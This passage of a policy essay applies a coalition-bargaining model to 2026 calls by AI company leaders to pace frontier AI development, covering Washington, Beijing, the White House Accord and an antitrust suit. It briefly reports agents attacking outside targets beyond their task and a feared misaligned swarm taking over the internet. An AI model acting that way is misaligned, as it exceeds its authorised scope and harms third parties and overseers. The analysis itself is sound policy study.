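A notice period would reduce B's temptation to leave. If B had to give A four months' notice, A could prepare to end its own restraint when B left, so B would have little chance to benefit from A holding back alone. This works only if A can detect whether B has started racing before the four months are up.

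Requiring notice protects the pact less if D changes its mind, because D contributes money. The members could instead ask D to deposit all five years of payments with a custodian before the pact begins. If D could not get the money back by leaving, it would save only its own cost of restraint, 1. Even if it later had doubts, it could not stop the payments to B before the first renewal.

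## A real case, the 2026 calls to slow frontier AI

Between July and December 2026, heads of the leading American AI companies called publicly for something like the leaders' pact in the four-actor example. The same steps apply to their proposals: listing the actors, estimating how much of the danger each group could remove, and working out what each member would gain and give up. Nobody can put numbers on the last step, because none of these actors has published p, L and c for the same event. But their statements show which members the coalition lacks and what kinds of objections keep them out.

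### What the proposers asked for

Employees acted first, launching an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on July 28, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The signatories, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies, included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to back international work on technical tools and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. They wrote that AI companies believe they may be close to automating their own research, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories gave up very little by signing, and the tools would not remove any risk until somebody used them.

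On September 12, Amodei (2026) asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. The first was that AI's growing ability to help build its successors had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets unrelated to their task, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet.

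The essay proposes three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators employee-like access so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help to overcome legal obstacles. Third, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Pacing would mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. Amodei was explicit that it does not mean halting training.

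ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) sets out what the third step might contain, from easiest to hardest. Governments could ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They could agree to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest measure would be a "speed limit" on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves. Amodei argued that going from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up "relatively little strategic advantage". A ban on AI-made biological weapons would require little sacrifice from either government, but it would do almost nothing about loss of control. The speed limit bears directly on that danger, but it also has the highest c.

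By November, Amodei had turned to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and wanted the United States to keep its export controls on advanced chips while seeking safety agreements with China.

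Other leaders endorsed parts of this. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News. He welcomed federal safety standards but said the company need not wait for them. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Martin) reports that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within a day of the September essay. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) names Hassabis and Musk among those who backed it. Both reportedly supported a slower pace in general, which commits a company to less than agreeing to a specific step, as Altman did with embedded evaluators.

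No company in the group promised to slow its own development regardless of what the others did. Martin calls their position a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. If that assurance would be enough for both to slow down, the game is a stag hunt instead.

They face large costs. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week of the September calls. Altman postponed OpenAI's share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions". But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at the same time. Postponing the share sale may be a real sacrifice, but it does not reduce what OpenAI's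 systems can do.

### Who is outside the group

The supporters control many of the most capable American systems, but other developers could continue without them. Martin's list of companies whose leaders agreed does not include Meta, although the chief scientist of Meta's AI division had signed the employees' letter. On December 1, Amazon released Ergo, a model whose weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) anyone can download. Nvidia matters as a supplier of chips that many developers use for training.

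According to the bank JPMorgan, two Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, released open-weight models during the summer that came close to the American frontier and were much cheaper to run. Qi (2026) quotes this assessment in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Qi also cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%.

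A slowdown reduces the leaders' lead time, which is hard to calculate from benchmark percentages. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) estimated the lead in months. As of December 3, he put the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and Amazon's Ergo about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated a wider gap in cybersecurity, of six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. These comparisons exclude unreleased models, so the leaders' true advantage may be longer.

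### How much time the supporting firms could buy alone

Suppose the supporting firms are three months ahead and cut their speed by half, while the best follower keeps its pace. The follower draws level after six months. By then the frontier is three months behind where it would otherwise have been. If the leaders stop completely, the follower draws level after three months, and the frontier is again three months behind. Either way, further restraint by the leaders delays nothing, because the follower now sets the pace. A group that slows down alone can therefore delay the frontier by no more than its lead:

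longest delay = the group's lead over the best developer outside it

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 2025 draft treaty, gives a similar estimate, that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months. Raschka's figures suggest that this is high for general capability, while Epoch's suggest that it is about right for cybersecurity.

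Amodei hoped for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels, which he wrote could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to work on alignment. Three to six months is well short of that. Even one wait of 60 to 90 days between generations could use up most of a three-month lead if followers did not wait too, although developers could do other work in the meantime.

The calculation assumes that followers would progress just as fast if the leaders slowed down, but their pace might change. Amodei accuses Chinese laboratories of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. To the extent that they depend on it, slower American progress would slow them too, and the American laboratories could delay for longer than their lead without being overtaken. However, a follower that saw a chance to overtake might attract more money and staff and progress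 faster.

Firms can also remove risk without slowing development. The agents in the Hugging Face incident belonged to an American company, and better checks inside that company might have stopped them regardless of what anyone in China did. The supporting firms could probably do a good deal by themselves to reduce dangers from the leaders' own systems in the next few months. The case for acting alone is weaker over several years, because by then other developers will have built systems as capable as today's best.

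So who must join depends on the time span. Over a few months, the coalition may need only the leading American developers. Over several years, it must also include the Chinese developers or a government able to restrain them. Even in the short run, one firm can undermine the slowdown. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Leicht says that with one major developer outside the consensus, "we still face almost as much risk". This is similar to Polborn's finding that the least cautious developer determines the danger for everyone.

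The US government builds no frontier models, but unlike D in the example, which can only contribute money, it can give companies legal permission to coordinate, force reluctant American developers to comply, and negotiate with China. Leicht says that the government would have to remove regulatory barriers, turn the industry's consensus into law so that nobody defects, and then extend it internationally. The companies can do none of these things. A government that dislikes the idea can also obstruct it.

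### Objections in Washington

Trump's public statements combine several reasons to refuse. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, which points to a low p. Two days after Amodei's essay, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Forlini (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that the same post included the line "Whoever wins AI, wins!", and anyone who believes that has a high c however great the danger.

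By November Trump's tone had changed. In *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, Reuters (2026) quoted him saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China. If he means it, his objection is at least partly about falling behind, and Chinese restraint would reduce that risk. Beijing has not offered him matching limits with a reliable way to check them, but such an offer would help separate the two explanations. If he still refused, low concern would look more likely, though so would worry about domestic growth or distrust of the checks.

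House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the country would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium on AI development, and that AI companies can regulate themselves. The first remark is about the downside of restraint and assumes that China would not stop. It doesn't show how likely he thinks a catastrophe is. It also responds to a stronger proposal than Amodei's, since Amodei rejects a moratorium too. Johnson's faith in self-regulation might reflect a low risk estimate or a low opinion of government rules.

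Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent comes closest to accepting a shared danger. In September he said that AI laboratories should answer for what they create but that staying ahead of China was important, according to Qi, who cites Reuters. In a speech on November 10, he spoke of guarding against shared risks and of the need for "new areas of risk management" as the technology advances. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarises his view as continued competition with joint work to reduce risks. His remarks fit a low p as well as they fit a moderate p with a high c, since exchanging advice on testing requires little enough sacrifice to attract a sceptic.

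The objection from Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, is mainly about motive. Axios reports that he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry's strongest companies shape to suit themselves. A person could hold that view at any level of p. For example, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the technology scholar Dave Karpf regards the present race as a recipe for the worst possible outcomes, but he still does not want Amodei to decide its pace, because Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

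If the terms are fixed and somebody can check compliance, another actor's gain under the surplus formula depends on its own p, r, L and c. The proposer's motive matters only indirectly. An actor that suspects the motive has reason to discount the proposer's warnings, which keeps p low, and to expect terms that favour the proposer, which raises c.

The government responded to the summer's safety failures with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. Basu describes a one-page text that provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, though Trump called it "morally binding". Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility",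 while Amodei called it only "a start".

Meta and Nvidia joined the accord because it requires less. It sets no limit on the pace of development, so a company can sign it without weakening its competitive position. Outside evaluators might still catch dangerous behaviour, and their reports could later help companies trust one another. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

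Neither Meta nor Nvidia has to explain why it went no further, and several explanations fit their conduct. Nvidia sells more chips when developers race, so the prospect of lost sales could be enough to explain its position. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, expresses no hostility to safety work and said at the White House that safety "is how trust is earned". Meta may see less danger than the four supporting companies do, may be unwilling to stop while it is trying to catch up, or may prefer the government's version. Its senior researchers' signatures on the employees' letter show that some people there take the danger seriously, but they don't speak for the people who can commit the company.

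### Objections in Beijing

The Chinese government rejected the September proposals within two days. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that fear-mongering and confrontation would hamper efforts towards sound global governance of AI. "Fear-mongering" suggests that the danger is exaggerated. But Guo did not say there was no danger, and at the September summit Xi said that AI must develop under human control.

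Commentators in China focused on motive. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst whom Qi quotes, argued that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. Ma also predicted that no company would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Such distrust would lower r even for someone who feared catastrophe. Brosi Babic, a professor in Hong Kong, told Forlini that Amodei's essay was "self-serving editorializing" at a time when the American lead was shrinking. Global Times chooses its experts, so agreement among them is weak evidence of what Chinese officials privately believe.

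In his proposal, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". He also urged Washington to tighten chip controls and act against distillation. For Beijing, accepting would mean staying behind while losing some of the means of catching up. A laggard that expects to overtake the leader can refuse such terms even if its estimate of the probability of catastrophe, p, is fairly high.

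George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, similarly told Forlini that Xi is unhappy with American attempts to contain China's progress and sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance. Paul Triolo, of the advisory firm DGA, says that Xi wants a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models, but that the two countries do not yet agree on which models to test or how.

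Singer expects that Beijing's position could change once Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. That evidence would raise p. Beijing's position could also change through c, if Washington paired its request with something China wanted. The public proposals have so far come with tighter controls, so China's refusal does not show how it would respond to better terms.

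### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh among the results. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to report.

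Bessent gave some details of the plan in his November speech, saying he expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in control of the technology, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development.

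Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they also agreed people should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

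All of this requires little of either side, which is probably why they could agree on it so quickly. A government that puts the risk at almost nothing loses very little by taking a call, and a warning from the other side might prevent an accident from spreading or from looking like an attack. The channel does not restrain either country's developers, so it removes little of the danger that Amodei described. It might be more valuable as a first test of whether each government reports honestly, because a later pact would need that trust.

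### The antitrust suit

American companies also face a legal obstacle at home. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's company, also known as xAI). They allege that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

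US antitrust law generally allows a company to slow down by its own decision, even if its rivals decide to do the same. It is more likely to be a problem when competitors agree to slow down together, since a joint promise to hold back a product can deprive customers of the benefits of competition. The plaintiffs therefore have to show an agreement, and several executives praising the same essay in one weekend is much weaker evidence of one than a signed contract. Whatever its outcome, the suit illustrates the legal risk that a more definite pact might carry. Plaintiffs who win such cases can collect three times their losses.

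The law creates the most difficulty for the features that make a coalition work. In the four-actor example, A's best offer to B is conditional restraint, but between two companies that offer is an invitation to agree. Side payments look even worse, since one competitor would be paying another to hold back. Checking compliance can also be awkward if rivals must share their development plans.

Anthropic's first step avoids most of this, because each company can admit evaluators on its own. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. They can both be right, because Altman's point holds for measures a company takes alone, and Amodei needs the waiver for the shared limits in the second step.

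In November, *AI & Antitrust* (US Chamber of Commerce, 2026) published legal experts' answers to a question about an exemption. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would show companies which agreements the government is unlikely to challenge, but it would not stop subscribers from suing. A law that imposed the same limits on every developer would be legally safer, because companies would be following the government's rules rather than an agreement among themselves, and it would also cover Meta and Amazon.

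Leicht notes that some people think the president could also invoke antitrust provisions to stop the industry from coordinating. If they are right, the companies would need the government's consent for any binding agreement, however worried their leaders were.

### What the reluctant have been offered

The proposers have offered very little to those who would lose from cooperating. Altman told Fortune that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. Prestige is a real inducement and requires no sacrifice from those who offer it, but neither leader responded by moving towards a slowdown. Amodei assured American officials that pacing AI development need not mean losing the country's lead, but that assurance makes the plan less attractive to China.

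The two governments did exchange trade concessions at their summits. They arranged tariff reductions on $30 billion of goods in September, and the November talks covered reductions of roughly $60 billion. Neither government appears to have tied these reductions to restraint on AI. The United States tightened its limits on advanced AI chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance.

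Chips are the most obvious thing Washington could offer, but also among the most dangerous, because more computing power would help Chinese developers catch up. Washington could avoid that risk by offering trade concessions, or help with testing and safeguards that doesn't also make the models more capable. Companies have offered even less. None of the supporters has publicly proposed sharing profits with a rival that slows down or compensating Nvidia for lost sales.

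The table lists the main actors, what each would add to the coalition and what might induce it to join. The possible inducements in the fourth column follow from each actor's position, but nobody knows whether they would be enough.

| Actor | Position by early December 2026 | What the coalition lacks without it | Possible inducement | Offered so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI | Leaders support a slower pace; Anthropic and OpenAI accept embedded evaluators | Control of many of the most capable American systems | Assurance that rivals will match them; legal protection for joint limits | Amodei has asked for an antitrust waiver |
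| Meta | Signed the White House Accord; not among the companies reported to back the September call | Restraint by a large American developer | A law that binds every competitor equally | Amodei has outlined such a law |
| Amazon | No reported part in the proposals | Restraint by the maker of the leading American open-weight model | The same law | The same outline |
| Nvidia | Signed the Accord; no support for slowing | Help in tracking and limiting computing power | Permission to sell more chips to developers that comply | Nothing reported |
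| US government | Prefers self-regulation; has agreed to a dialogue and incident channel with China | Legal permission, binding rules and a negotiator | Matching Chinese limits that it can check; credit for a deal | Altman's suggestion of a Nobel Prize |
| Chinese government | Rejects the slowdown; has agreed to the same dialogue and channel | Authority over Chinese developers | Trade concessions tied to restraint; help with safety testing; terms that do not fix its place behind the United States | An exchange of testing practice, alongside tighter chip controls |
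| Moonshot AI and Z.ai | No reported part in the proposals | Restraint by developers that could soon match today's best public models | Access to foreign markets; shared safety methods | Nothing reported |
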